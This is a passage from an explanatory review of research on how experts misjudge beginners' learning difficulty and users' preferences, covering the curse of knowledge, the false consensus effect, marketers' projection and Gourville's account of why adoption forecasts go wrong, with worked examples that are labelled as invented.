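The experiments on adjustment and the trivia experiments are compatible if effort mainly improves calibration. A software developer who knows that beginners struggle can double every estimate of how long they will need, and the average may then be about right. But a developer who has installed the program hundreds of times finishes every step in seconds, so their own experience no longer shows which step will stop a beginner, and thinking harder will not recover that information. The developer may set aside enough time to help beginners with installation and still write instructions for the wrong step.

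New information can replace the lost cues. Wei, Soderstrom and Meade (2025), in *Making judgments of learning (JOLs) for oneself versus others*, reviewed research on how people predict what others will remember. In one experiment, some participants heard learners try to recall sentences, while others heard only noise. Everyone overestimated the learners at first. In later rounds, those who had heard the attempts predicted as accurately as the learners themselves, and more accurately than those who had heard noise.

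Although knowledge distorts estimates in other ways, recent experience as a learner can help people interpret what they observe. In another study, participants who watched a video of someone learning words assumed that the person would better remember the words that took longer to study. Participants who had first studied the words themselves concluded the opposite, because they took longer study as a sign that a word was harder.

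The trivia participants had learned the answers minutes earlier and knew where they had learned them. An expert, by contrast, may not remember ever having been ignorant of a term, and so may not realize it needs explaining. Tullis and Feder expect people to be more biased if they make their estimates after forgetting where their knowledge came from. Real experts may therefore have both too few cues and too little awareness of which knowledge is unusual. *Remembering others’ knowledge*, a study of how people keep track of what a learning partner knows, notes that researchers still need to examine the effect of the judge's own expertise. It suggests that the bias may mainly affect the guesses people make when they have no memory of what the other person knows.

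### How large the effect is in adults

Researchers disagree about how strongly knowledge biases adults' reasoning, particularly about false beliefs. In *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs*, Birch and Bloom (2007) told adults about a girl named Vicki who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin to another container and rearranges all four, so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Participants estimated the chance that Vicki would look first in each container.

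Vicki cannot know about the move, so the violin's real location should not affect the answer. Yet people who knew it was in the red container gave red a 34% chance, compared with 23% among people who did not know where it was. Knowing it was in the purple container, which stood somewhere else, had no significant effect. Birch and Bloom concluded that knowledge biases adults when it points to something the other person might plausibly do.

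Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, repeated the test in seven experiments with 3,074 people, about twenty times as many as in the original. They estimated the effect of knowing the location at d = 0.20, less than half the original 0.47. In their largest experiment, people who knew that the violin was in the red container gave red a 22.1% chance, compared with 16.5% among those who didn't. The original study, with about 50 people in each group, had only a 17% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20.

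Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt also questioned whether the task measures bias toward one's own knowledge. In one experiment, people who knew that the violin was in the purple container gave the red container a higher chance than people who did not know where the violin was (30.7% against 22.2%), although nothing they knew pointed to red. In the combined data, knowing that the violin was in the red container did not significantly reduce the chance people gave to the blue one, where Vicki had left it. They concluded that the effect may be too small to matter much in everyday life.

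Other tests have given mixed results. *A new paper and pencil task reveals adult false belief reasoning bias* (Coburn, Bernstein and Begeer, 2014) found a bias with a task that allowed answers on a continuous scale. *Rethinking egocentric bias* (O'Connor, Lucas and Riggs, 2024) tracked computer-mouse movements and found no sign that adults first have to overcome a bias toward their own knowledge. *How to eliminate (and even reverse) egocentric bias in perspective taking* (Samuel, Cole and colleagues, 2025) reports that the bias can disappear or even reverse.

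These small or absent effects contrast with the large one in the flickering-picture experiment. One likely reason is that participants learn from the violin story exactly what Vicki saw, whereas people who watched the pictures had to guess what their classmates would notice. That would fit the idea that missing cues cause much of the error, though the tasks also differ in other ways. A designer forecasting how the public will cope with a new product is usually more like the people who watched the pictures, because nobody has told the designer what each user knows.

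## Misjudging how hard a product is to learn

In *The Curse of Expertise* (1999), Pamela Hinds tested whether experts misjudge how long beginners need to learn to use a mobile phone, at a time when many people had never used one. She asked experienced phone salespeople, intermediate users and novices to predict how long novices would take over basic tasks, such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. She then timed novices doing the tasks.

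According to OpenSesame, an online training company, a study found that the more expertise people had, the more they underestimated the time a beginner would take. Billeter, Kalra and Loewenstein (2011), in *Underpredicting Learning after Initial Experience with a Product*, cite the same study as finding that experts made larger errors than people with intermediate skill.

Hinds found that the salespeople underestimated how long beginners would take, but some popular accounts report the opposite. The blog Conversable Economist, repeating another blogger's summary, reports that the salespeople's estimates were about twice as long as beginners actually took. The direction of the error matters in practice because a company whose experts underestimate learning time will write too little help for its customers, rather than too much.

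Besides knowing more about phones than other users, salespeople spend their days telling customers that phones are easy to use, and may come to believe it. Hinds's second study addressed this problem by varying people's expertise within the experiment, and those with more expertise again made less accurate predictions.

Hinds also tried to correct the experts' estimates by asking them to recall learning the task and by giving them a list of problems that beginners commonly have. Neither method helped. OpenSesame concludes that experts can't ignore what they know, however hard they try. Two failed methods are not enough to show that, and neither told the experts how long any beginner had actually taken.

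The list's failure is the more surprising of the two, since people who see a list of a task's parts usually predict longer times. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a medical study that may explain why it failed. Doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, and some first read a list of the features visible in the picture. The list made trainee doctors more accurate but made family doctors and dermatologists less accurate, apparently because it interfered with their usual way of examining a patient. Experts may also benefit less from a list when predicting a beginner's time, though that is a different task.

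### Why intermediate users may predict better

Larrick and Feiler describe how a skill changes with practice. A learner driver follows explicit instructions, such as checking the blind spot before changing lanes, and has to concentrate on each one. After thousands of hours the driver does all this without thinking and finds it hard to break the skill down into steps. Someone with intermediate experience knows what the task involves, unlike a complete novice, but still has to pay attention to parts of it.

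The experts in Hinds's study divided the voicemail tasks into as many steps as the beginners did, according to OpenSesame, which does not quite fit this account. They knew the steps existed but misjudged how hard each one would be to learn. This error is closer to the loss of cues that Tullis and Feder found in their trivia experiments.

Intermediate users might also predict better without understanding beginners any better. Suppose a beginner needs 30 minutes for a set of tasks, an intermediate user needs 10 and an expert needs 2. If the intermediate user and the expert each triple their own time to allow for a beginner's inexperience, the intermediate user will predict 30 minutes and the expert will predict 6. The intermediate user is right only because their own time is closer to the beginner's. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask both groups to predict which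 steps beginners find hardest, as well as how long beginners take overall. If intermediate users' only advantage is that their own times are closer, they should do no better than experts at picking out the hard steps.

Salespeople deal with beginners all the time, yet they had not learned to predict how beginners would do. Larrick and Feiler stress that experience improves judgment only when people get quick and clear feedback. Weather forecasters find out within a day whether it rained, and when they give a 90% chance of rain, it rains about 90% of the time. A phone salesperson seldom sees the customer trying to retrieve a message at home. Skill is also specific to a task, so being good at using a phone does not make someone good at predicting how others will use it.

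### Instructions that only an expert can follow

An expert who misjudges the difficulty of a product may also write its instructions. Larrick and Feiler reproduce a passage used in a 1972 memory experiment. It describes arranging things into groups, not doing too many at once, and repeating the procedure later. Most people remember little of it, but people who know beforehand that it describes doing laundry remember the key steps in the right order. Someone writing a product manual always knows what the procedure is for, and so reads the manual like the people who knew the passage was about laundry.

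In *Bothered by Abstraction* (2001), Hinds, Michael Patterson and Jeffrey Pfeffer had experts and beginners instruct novices on an electronic circuit-wiring task. The experts' instructions contained more abstract and advanced statements and fewer concrete ones. Novices who received the beginners' instructions performed better on the task and reported fewer problems with the instructions. But when the novices moved on to a different wiring task, those with the experts' instructions did better, which suggests that the abstract ideas carried over from one circuit to another.

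Expert instructions may therefore suit a customer who will use a product for years and meet many different problems with it. But a new customer may never get past the first task.

Experts also leave things out. Paul reports in *The Science of Smart* that Ken Koedinger, who studies human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that experts can put only about 30% of their knowledge into words. The share is probably much higher for saving a voicemail message than for diagnosing a rash. Larrick and Feiler note that researchers who try to build experts' judgment into AI systems have to combine several techniques, because experts' descriptions of how they decide are often incomplete or wrong.

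### How well designers predict performance

Designers might be expected to do better than salespeople, since it is their job to think about users. Human Factors International, a usability consulting company, cites two papers from 1993 as clear evidence that designers have trouble predicting how people will perform with their systems: Robert Bailey's *Performance vs preference* and Thomas Tullis's *Is user interface design just common sense?* (This is a different Tullis from the psychologist who ran the trivia experiments.)

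In 2001 Bailey asked 101 website designers and usability professionals about two comparisons from a Nokia study of typing on mobile phones. The first compared typing with the thumb of the hand holding the phone and typing with the index finger of the other hand. The index finger was 12% faster, and 77% of respondents chose it. The second compared the ordinary method, in which users pressed a key several times to reach some letters, with T9, which needed one press per letter and predicted the word from a dictionary. Only 42% correctly chose T9.

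Human Factors International reports typing speeds of 33 words per minute with T9 and 21 with the ordinary method, and calls T9 35% faster. Those speeds amount to 57% more words per minute, or about 36% less time per word. The designers had noticed a small difference but missed a large one.

The poll is weak evidence for the curse of knowledge, however. Random guessing between two options would give about 50%, and 42% of 101 people is not clearly different from that. Some of the designers may never have used T9, in which case they went wrong because they knew too little. They also underrated the newer method, whereas the curse should make experts overestimate how easy a familiar product is. Some of the speeds in the Nokia paper may also have come from a model rather than from timing people, as its title, *Predicting text entry speed on mobile phones*, suggests.

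### Finding the hard steps with a stopwatch

Instead of asking designers which steps are hard, a company can time both groups. The novice-expert ratio compares them on each step of a task:

novice-expert ratio = beginners' average time on the step / experts' average time on the step

A high ratio marks a step that depends on something experts know and beginners do not. Here are some invented times for saving a voicemail message:

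| Step | Experts | Beginners | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the voicemail number | 4 s | 12 s | 3 |
| Listen to the message | 20 s | 22 s | 1.1 |
| Save the message | 2 s | 40 s | 20 |
| Whole task | 26 s | 74 s | 2.8 |

A designer who tripled the experts' total to allow for beginners being slower would predict 78 seconds and be almost exactly right. But the total wouldn't show that beginners have nearly all their trouble with saving the message. In Tullis and Feder's terms, the designer's estimate would have good calibration and no resolution. Beginners take longer over saving than over any other step, and the ratio of their time to the experts' shows that the delay isn't built into the step, as it is with listening to a 20-second message.

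The ratio has weaknesses. Beginners who give up have no completion time, and leaving them out makes the hardest steps look easier than they are. When experts take only a second or two, a small error in timing them can change the ratio a lot. A high ratio on the first attempt may also fall quickly on the second, once the beginner has found the right button. The method requires real beginners, so it is a form of user testing rather than a substitute for it.

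### What beginners expect after a first try

Beginners need time to learn, but they decide whether to continue before they know how good they will become. In the first of six experiments by Billeter and colleagues, 48 people learned to trace a star while looking only at its reflection in a mirror. They had to draw an unbroken line between the edges of two nested stars and start again if they touched an edge. They had four five-minute rounds to complete as many tracings as they could.

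The participants predicted their results for all four rounds after reading the instructions and again after practicing for two minutes, then updated their predictions after each round. Most of their pay came from the tracings they completed, at 25 cents each, but for each round there was a one-in-six chance that a wrong prediction would reduce their pay.

| Correct tracings | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
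|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted before practice | 8.5 | 10.6 | 12.2 | 13.7 |
| Predicted after practice | 4.6 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| Actual | 5.8 | 10.3 | 14.4 | 17.3 |

Before practicing, people expected to complete nearly 50% more tracings in the first round than they did. After two minutes with the mirror, they became too pessimistic. They expected to complete 7.9 tracings in the last round, but they passed that number in the second round and completed more than twice as many in the last. Their predictions didn't become accurate until just before the fourth round, after 15 minutes of tracing.

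People underestimated how fast they would learn even before they tried tracing. They expected to gain 5.1 tracings between the first and last rounds, and lowered that prediction to 3.3 after practicing, but they actually gained 11.4. At first, they also overestimated their starting level, which partly hid how little improvement they expected.

Warnings did not correct the pessimism, just as reminders had failed with Hinds's experts. In a T-shirt folding experiment, Billeter and colleagues told some participants that people usually overestimate how well they will do before they start and underestimate it afterwards, but these participants predicted no more accurately than those who had no warning. In another mirror-tracing experiment, 25 students heard the warning before they practiced and a reminder afterwards. The reminder raised their average prediction for the first round from 5.3 tracings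 to 5.4, but they completed 8.3.

Billeter and colleagues explain the beginner's error as the reverse of the expert's. Early practice is slow and takes conscious effort, and beginners cannot imagine doing the task automatically, while experts who now do it automatically cannot remember the effort. In their last experiment, people rated the difficulty of mirror tracing at 5.7 out of 7 after first trying it and expected it to fall to 5.0 by the fourth round, but it fell to 4.2. The more people underestimated how automatic the task would become, the more they tended to underestimate their own performance, with correlations of just over 0.4.

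That fits the explanation but does not prove it, because anyone who expects to stay slow will probably expect the work to stay hard. A simpler possibility, also raised in the paper, is that people start from their latest result and adjust too little for what they will learn. Epley and colleagues proposed the same process for judgments about other people.

The size of the error varies greatly between tasks. In an experiment with the Dvorak keyboard, which arranges the letters differently from a standard one, students completed one round of typing and then predicted how they would do in the second. Those who had made no earlier prediction expected to type 17.9 words and typed 20.0, so their predictions were about 10% too low. The paper tested only physical skills, whereas learning a budgeting app mostly means understanding it. But Billeter (2008), the dissertation on which the paper draws,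 also found support for the effect in learning mental skills.

### From pessimism to giving up

This pessimism may lower what people will pay. Billeter and colleagues asked 33 students what the Dvorak keyboard was worth to them before and after they tried it. Some of the answers determined whether a student received a keyboard or cash, which gave students a reason to answer honestly. The average fell from $8.30 to $6.58. But the students may have found they disliked the keyboard, or corrected an inflated first impression. Billeter and colleagues did not ask how fast the students expected to improve, so the results don't show which of these reasons explains the drop.

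None of the six experiments measured whether people gave up, so Billeter and colleagues rely on figures from other sources. A ski industry report found that 85% of people who try snowboarding never take it up for long. Another source reports that buyers spend an average of 20 minutes trying to operate a new electronic device before they give up, and that half of the products they return as defective work properly. These figures show that many people stop early, but not why they stop. A snowboarder may quit because of the cost or the cold, and someone who returns a working camera may have wanted a different one.

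If pessimism about learning does cause some people to quit, it makes an expert's underestimate more damaging. In the budgeting app example, a beginner needs 60 minutes to learn the app, but the designer expects it to take 30. That mistake alone should be harmless if users are willing to spend 90 minutes. But if a user expects to need another two hours after the first ten frustrating minutes, they will give up on an app that would have been worth the effort. The designer won't understand why, because they expected the user to be a third of the way through by then.

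The two errors run in opposite directions, but both make actual use fall short of the designer's forecast, because the designer's error raises the forecast and the user's error lowers use. Correcting only the designer's error would not make the forecast accurate. A designer who knew that the app took exactly 60 minutes to learn would still expect people with 90 minutes to spare to keep going.

Before they first try a product, however, customers are also optimistic about learning it. They may buy it for that reason, and early sales will then seem to confirm the designer's forecast. Billeter and colleagues suggest that companies might do best to sell such products before customers have tried them, while they are still optimistic, but this could increase sales without increasing adoption.

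Help during the first attempts may do more. One of the three researchers was involved when a national airline introduced self-service check-in kiosks. Passengers kept standing in the ordinary line, so the airline placed staff beside the kiosks to help them learn. When an employer requires people to use a product, they may get past the difficult stage without such help, and their early pessimism will matter less. Early pessimism is most likely to reduce adoption when people can return within minutes to what they used before.

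## Misjudging what users want

A product that is easy to learn may still be useless, and experts can misjudge its usefulness as well as its difficulty, for different reasons. The designer of a budgeting app may wrongly assume that users know what "reconcile" means. This error about users' knowledge is the curse of knowledge in the strict sense. The designer may also enjoy sorting every purchase into categories by hand and wrongly assume that users will too, which is projection, an error about their tastes.

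Business writers often confuse projection with the curse of knowledge. The marketing columnist Andrew Tindall (2025) reports research in which marketers overestimated by 40% how famous brand assets are (the logos, colors and other signs by which people recognize a brand). Tindall calls this the false consensus effect, or projection. But the column explains the error by saying that marketers know far more about brands than consumers do, which is the curse of knowledge.

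Sometimes experts misjudge users both because they know more and because they care about different things. An engineer who knows how often companies lose customers' data may want strong encryption in a budgeting app and assume that the public wants it too. Some users would agree if they knew about the leaks, so the engineer's mistake about them comes from knowledge. Others still wouldn't care, so the mistake about them comes from assuming that they share the engineer's priorities.

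### The false consensus effect

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, reported four studies in which people estimated how common various hypothetical and real choices were. People thought a choice was more common if they had made it themselves. They also thought a choice revealed more about someone's personality if it differed from their own.

The false consensus effect is a difference between two groups' estimates, and neither group has to be far from the truth. Suppose half of all users want a feature. If those who want it guess 55% and the rest guess 45%, the effect is present, but everyone is only five points off. The errors can also be large. SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, describes a sample in which 30% of college students believed in technologically advanced alien life. Those students estimated that about 60% of their peers agreed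 with them.

Part of the false consensus effect comes from people understanding the question differently. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* found that the effect was larger for general questions than for specific ones, which left less room for interpretation. An engineer asked whether the public wants "an assistant" in a budgeting app may picture one that quietly finds forgotten subscriptions, while a customer pictures one that interrupts. They may seem to have different tastes because they are judging different products.

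### Managers who imagine the customer

Marketers often try to avoid projecting their own preferences onto customers by putting themselves in the customer's place. Hattula, Herzog and colleagues tested whether this works in *Managerial Empathy Facilitates Egocentric Predictions of Consumer Preferences* (2015). They ran four experiments with 480 experienced marketing managers, covering product development, advertising, pricing and celebrity endorsement.

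In the procedure Hattula describes, the managers first gave their own opinion of a product or an advertising campaign. Half of them then described a typical consumer and imagined that person's thoughts and reactions, while the other half received no such instruction. Finally, all of them predicted what consumers would want. The managers who had imagined a consumer relied more on their own opinions than the others did. Most participants had expected the opposite, with 76.7% saying the exercise would reduce projection, according to *How Customer Empathy Is Damaging Your Brand*, in the trade magazine B&T.

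Masaki Ishida's Japanese research report, *Lead Users' Evaluation of Really New Products and a Test of the False Consensus Effect* (2023), describes one of the experiments, which involved 233 managers and two video advertisements for Rolex watches. The managers imagined that they worked for Rolex and had to predict accurately how consumers would respond to each advertisement. The more a manager liked an advertisement, the more they expected consumers to like it, and the predictions were inaccurate. In another task, managers predicted how a typical consumer would rate a car on six features. The American Marketing Association's press release, *Predicting consumer preferences?* (2015), describes the car as the subject of all four experiments, which does not match the range of decisions listed in the paper.

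Hattula and colleagues attribute the result to managers being consumers too. At work they normally think as managers, but an instruction to think like a consumer activates their private identity as someone who shops and has favorite brands. Their own tastes then come to mind more easily.

Epley and colleagues' theory that people start from their own view and adjust too little could also explain this result. Describing a typical consumer may make the manager's starting point more vivid without adding any information about real customers. Under either explanation, the exercise fails because the manager has to invent the customer.

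Market research on what typical consumers preferred did not solve the problem. Managers in two of the experiments received it, but the more they took the consumer's perspective, the less they valued and used it. Hattula did not know why. Perhaps a customer they had just imagined in detail seemed more real to them than a table of percentages.

This finding is more worrying than the projection itself. Personal taste may be the best guide available to a manager with no data, but a manager who sets good data aside gives up accuracy for nothing. Doubts about market research cannot explain why the exercise made a difference. There can be good reasons for those doubts, because people don't always buy what they say they want, but they apply just as much to managers who had not been imagining a customer.

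### Warnings and unfamiliar products

In the last experiment, managers projected their own preferences onto customers less when they knew about the problem and were told to keep those preferences out of their predictions. They could take the customer's perspective without falling back on their own tastes.

This is a better result than warnings produced when people had to judge difficulty, where Hinds's experts and the mirror-tracing beginners kept making the same mistakes. A manager who likes a car knows it and can correct for that preference, whereas an expert who can no longer see which step is hard doesn't know what to correct for.

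SPSP, however, reports that neither teaching people about the false consensus effect nor offering large rewards for accuracy seems to eliminate it. Ishida lists several remedies that failed in earlier studies, including considering the opposite of one's own preference and correcting a prediction after making it. These findings do not strictly contradict the managers' result, since a warning can reduce projection without eliminating it.

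Herzog, Hattula and Darren Dahl returned to the question in 2021, and their results suggest that a warning's effect depends on the product. New Neuromarketing's *Could Projecting Your Preferences onto Prospects Make Your Market Prediction Inaccurate?* describes one experiment in which marketing managers read about a virtual reality headset. They rated how much they liked it and how sure they were that they would feel the same in three weeks. They then predicted how consumers would rate it and reported whether they had tried to ignore their own opinion. Managers who had tried to ignore their opinion projected it onto consumers less than those who hadn't if they were sure of it, but more if they were unsure.

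The managers in that experiment decided for themselves whether to ignore their opinions, so those who tried may have differed from the rest in other ways. But *Gute Entscheidungen treffen?*, a BVMC column by the marketing professor Marko Sarstedt, reports the same pattern across four studies with 550 managers. In another of the studies, managers advised an imaginary company's board on whether to launch AI-based apps. Managers who were unsure of their own preferences put a lot of effort into suppressing them and ended up projecting more. The researchers' explanation is that people have to keep thinking about a vague preference to control it, which gives it more influence.

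The 2015 warning may have worked partly because the managers were judging familiar things. Most adults know what they like in a car, but few have a settled opinion of a headset they have just read about. The American Marketing Association's *How Marketers Can Make Better Decisions by Avoiding the False Consensus Effect* raises this problem because marketers often have to predict reactions to new technologies. It also reports that marketers who followed the researchers' advice cut their prediction errors by more than half. An engineer who has used a prototype every day for a year probably has firmer preferences than a marketer who saw it yesterday, so the engineer may find them easier to set aside.

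According to the same summary, more than 70% of marketers project their preferences onto consumers. That figure seems to count the marketers who said they do this. New Neuromarketing reports that 82% of the managers recognized the effect as an influence on their predictions, and that 86.6% of these said they did it themselves, which comes to 71% of the whole group. The figure shows that marketers know about the problem, but it doesn't measure how many of them project or how badly. *Why Marketers Fail to Understand Their Customers* (2022) gives better evidence that training doesn't prevent projection, because it draws on six studies with 714 marketing executives.

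### When one's own taste is good evidence

Psychologists and marketers who study projection usually treat it as a mistake. Stephen Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, questioned the assumption that people would predict others' opinions better if they relied less on their own. Because most people hold the popular opinion, a person picked at random probably holds it too, and will often be right to expect others to agree.

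A little probability theory shows how much weight one's own opinion deserves. Suppose a forecaster has no idea what share of users want a feature, so that every share from 0% to 100% seems equally likely. If the forecaster then asks n randomly chosen users and k of them want it, the best estimate is:

estimated share = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Before any users have answered, the estimated share who want a feature is 50%. It rises to 67% after one user says they want it, or falls to 33% after one says they don't. Forecasters who are typical users can count themselves as that one user, so those who want the feature should guess 67% and those who don't should guess 33%. The two groups would show a large false consensus effect even though both had reasoned correctly.

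Forecasters' own opinions should matter much less once they have other evidence. If 20 out of 98 users in a survey want the feature, the formula gives 21%. Adding the forecaster as a 99th user who wants it raises the estimate to 21.8%. Anyone whose forecast moves much further than that is giving their own opinion more weight than a stranger's.

The formula only works if the forecaster resembles a randomly chosen user. Suppose two people forecast demand for three features of the budgeting app. Each predicts that 65% of users will want a feature if the forecaster wants it, and 35% if the forecaster doesn't. One forecaster has typical tastes and wants the bill reminders and the spending chart, while the other wants only the custom formulas.

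| Feature | Users who want it | Typical forecaster predicts | Untypical forecaster predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill reminders | 80% | 65% | 35% |
| Spending chart | 70% | 65% | 35% |
| Custom formulas | 20% | 35% | 65% |
| Average error | | 12 points | 42 points |

Someone who ignored their own taste and guessed 50% every time would be off by 27 points on average. Compared with that, projection cuts the typical forecaster's error by more than half but makes the atypical forecaster's error much worse. In the lens model, which Tullis and Feder used for trivia questions, the two forecasters rely equally on their own taste (utilization), but their tastes differ greatly in how well they predict what users want (validity). A study that measures only how closely predictions follow the forecaster's own taste therefore can't show whether projection makes those predictions less accurate.

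Hoch's results also suggest that accuracy depends on whom people are predicting. When people predicted attitudes, interests and purchases, the correlation between prediction and reality was 0.51 for their spouse but only 0.08 for the average American consumer. Spouses tend to resemble each other, but they also know each other well, so these figures alone aren't enough to tell how much projection helped.

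Ishida describes an experiment that comes closer to separating the two. Thirty-five couples who had been together for at least six months predicted each other's taste in furniture. All of them had had time to learn about their partner, but projecting their own taste onto their partner improved accuracy more for couples with similar tastes than for couples who disagreed.

In 1988 Hoch compared marketing managers with ordinary consumers and found that the consumers were better at predicting what consumers prefer. Ishida attributes this to the consumers knowing more about the beliefs and attitudes behind consumers' choices. The consumers may also have done well just by assuming that others shared their preferences, since they were more typical themselves. Either way, the managers' experience did not make up for how much they differed from the people they were predicting.

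Marketing expertise was also no help in a test about research findings rather than tastes. *Prediction of Consumer Behavior by Experts and Novices* had 16 academics, 12 practitioners and 43 high school students predict whether 105 hypotheses about consumers had turned out to be true. The practitioners were right 58.2% of the time, the students 56.6% and the academics 51.3%. No group did better than chance. With only 12 practitioners, the test could have been too small to detect a modest advantage, but there was no sign of a large one.

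### How typical technologists are of their users

Whether technologists should trust their own taste depends on how closely it matches their users', and there is little evidence about that. *When Empathic Managers Misunderstand Their Customers* (2012), an earlier version of Hattula and colleagues' work, called projection a bias because managers' tastes are "questionable predictors" of what customers want. The managers in the Rolex experiment were not a cross-section of the public, since their average age was 45 and fewer than a quarter were women. But people of different ages can like the same advertisement, so a difference in background is only weak evidence of a difference in taste.

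Most people who design software for a living chose to spend their days with technology, unlike ordinary users. The two groups are therefore likely to disagree most about whatever makes the technology interesting, such as settings to adjust or a clever new method. They may feel much the same about price and long forms. An engineer who is irritated by entering a password five times a day can reasonably guess that customers will be too. And an engineer who builds tools for other engineers may be a typical user in almost every respect.

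Forecasters with unusual tastes can overestimate or underestimate demand. In the review *Marketer's Prediction of Consumer Preferences at Idea Screening* (2023), Ishida warns that projection can lead companies to keep developing products that few people want. A company can also undervalue something that its customers care about but its staff do not. For example, some ChatGPT users were attached to the older model GPT-4o, which shows that customers can care about things that are easy for people inside a company to overlook.

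Ishida's own surveys suggest that the advice to distrust one's taste applies less to lead users, people who have a need months or years before most of the market and expect to benefit greatly from a product that meets it. By one estimate, they make up about 2.5% of a market, the same share as Rogers's innovators. Ishida asked people who had worked in a relevant industry to predict how consumers would rate an idea for a radically new product. The more these insiders resembled lead users, the smaller their errors were. In a second survey, the insiders who resembled lead users projected their own preferences more strongly than other insiders did, but still predicted better.

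Ishida's explanation is that insiders who use such products intensively and belong to user communities develop tastes like those of consumers. This is hard to reconcile with the definition of a lead user as someone ahead of the majority. Both could be true if an enthusiastic user inside a company is unlike the average customer but still closer to that customer than a colleague who never uses the product. The surveys also measured accuracy against consumers' opinions of an idea. People may like the idea of a new device and never buy one, so an enthusiast might predict opinions well and purchases badly.

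Technologists can check how typical their taste is before relying on it. The designer of the budgeting app could write down which of 20 features they personally like, then look up how many customers use each one. If the features the designer likes are also the most used, the designer's taste is probably a fair guide to the next similar feature. If they are the least used, the designer would do better to guess 50% than to project from their own taste. The check is least reliable for a new kind of product, because a designer and customers who agree about bill reminders may disagree about something none of them have tried.

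## From a wrong picture of users to a wrong adoption forecast

An adoption forecast depends on many beliefs about users, including how long they will take to learn the product and how much trouble they will accept. A simple model with invented numbers shows how an error in one of these beliefs affects the forecast.

Users adopt the budgeting app if learning it takes less time than they will tolerate. Tolerance varies evenly across the public from 0 to 60 minutes, so a sixth of users would give up within 10 minutes, another sixth between 10 and 20, and so on. If learning takes L minutes:

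share who adopt = (60 − L) / 60

Users need 30 minutes, so half of them adopt. The expert needs only 10. With a bias index w of 0.5, the expert expects users to need 20 minutes. The expert therefore forecasts adoption of 40/60, or 67%, which is 17 percentage points too high.

Those 17 points represent the people whose patience runs out between 20 and 30 minutes. The expert counts them as adopters, but they quit. If the public were more patient, with tolerance spread evenly from 0 to 240 minutes, the same mistake would produce a forecast of 92% against a true figure of 88%. If everyone's patience ran out between 20 and 30 minutes, the expert would forecast 100% and nobody would adopt.

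### How an expert can forecast too little

An engineer who has worked on the app for a year is no longer impressed that it sorts a month of purchases in a second, and knows many cases where it sorts them wrongly. A newcomer sees the sorting for the first time and knows of no faults, so may put up with more trouble than the engineer expects.

To add this to the model, suppose the app impresses newcomers so much that their tolerance ranges from 0 to 90 minutes. People as jaded as the engineer would tolerate 30 minutes at most. With w = 0.5, the engineer estimates the top of the public's range at 60 minutes, halfway between 30 and 90.

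| What the engineer misjudges | Expected learning time | Expected top of tolerance range | Forecast | True adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 min | 90 min | 67% | 67% |
| Learning time only | 20 min | 90 min | 78% | 67% |
| Appeal only | 30 min | 60 min | 50% | 67% |
| Both | 20 min | 60 min | 67% | 67% |

When the engineer misjudges both, the errors cancel and the forecast is exactly right. A good forecast therefore doesn't prove that the forecaster understands users. If the company timed beginners and told the engineer they need 30 minutes, the forecast would get worse, falling from 67% to 50%.

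### The ninefold gap

The marketing scholar John Gourville offered a different explanation in *Eager Sellers and Stony Buyers* (2006). He argued that forecasts go wrong mainly because people are attached to what they have. He based this on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size.

Whether something counts as a gain or a loss depends on what a person is used to. Customers of the online grocer Webvan didn't have to drive to the store or stand in line, but they couldn't pick out the best cuts of meat. Someone used to supermarkets would see being unable to choose their meat as a loss. Webvan's executives had spent months thinking about online shopping and probably saw it as normal, so they would have seen driving and standing in line as losses and choosing meat as a minor extra.

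Gourville claims that customers overvalue the benefits of the product they already have by a factor of three, and that developers overvalue the benefits of their new product by the same factor. If an innovation's gains and losses are actually equal, at one unit each, customers count the loss as three units and the gain as one, while the developer counts the gain as three and the loss as one. Their ratios of gain to loss, 1/3 and 3, differ by a factor of nine.

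The figure of nine compares two opinions of a product, not forecast sales with actual sales. In one of Gourville's cases, though, the sales forecast happened to be too high by a similar factor. The makers of the Segway, an electric scooter, sold 6,000 in the first 18 months against a projection of 50,000 to 100,000, which is 8 to 17 times as many. The other two cases include no forecast. Webvan spent more than $1 billion and went bankrupt in 2001, and TiVo, which made digital video recorders, had run up $600 million in operating losses by 2005.

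The article includes all three products because they disappointed, so it can't rule out that developers were just as attached to products that beat their forecasts. Gourville also cites failure rates of 40% to 90% for new products, but a high failure rate is not in itself a forecasting error. A company that launches ten snacks expecting to keep two has forecast well if eight fail.

### How well the factor of three holds up

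The evidence shows that customers value a good more when they own it, but it doesn't establish a precise ratio. In experiments by the economist Richard Thaler and colleagues, people who had just received a coffee mug wanted $7.12 on average to part with it, while people without one valued it at $3.12, a ratio of 2.3. In another trial the figures were $7.00 and $3.50, a ratio of 2.0. Gourville reports ratios of two to four for other goods, such as hunting licenses and wine, and says the ratio seems to rise the longer people own something.

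Three is the middle of that range, and squaring it magnifies any error. The gap would be fourfold with a factor of two on each side and sixteenfold with a factor of four.

Gourville cites no measurements for developers and assumes that people who have worked on a product overvalue it as much as owners overvalue their possessions. That is plausible, but unlike the owner of a coffee mug, a developer spends months reading reports of the product's faults. If developers turned out not to overvalue their products, the gap would shrink to a factor of three.

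A developer's attachment to a product can't produce a wrong forecast by itself, because the developer can love the product and still know that customers don't. It does so only when the developer also assumes that customers see the same value in the product. Gourville attributes this assumption to the curse of knowledge, but it may equally be projection.

### Features that people buy and barely use

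Gourville's customers are too reluctant to buy. In a computer game experiment, buyers were too eager.

In *A Tale of Two Judgments*, Zhao, Meyer and Han had 149 business students play a game in which they steered an icon around a grid, collecting cookies and avoiding a monster. The students played 15 practice games with one set of controls, either buttons or scroll bars, and then 15 more in which points earned money. Before the second set, 68 of them could bid for a version that had both kinds of control. Anyone who bid more than a hidden price of 120 points paid that price and got the new version.

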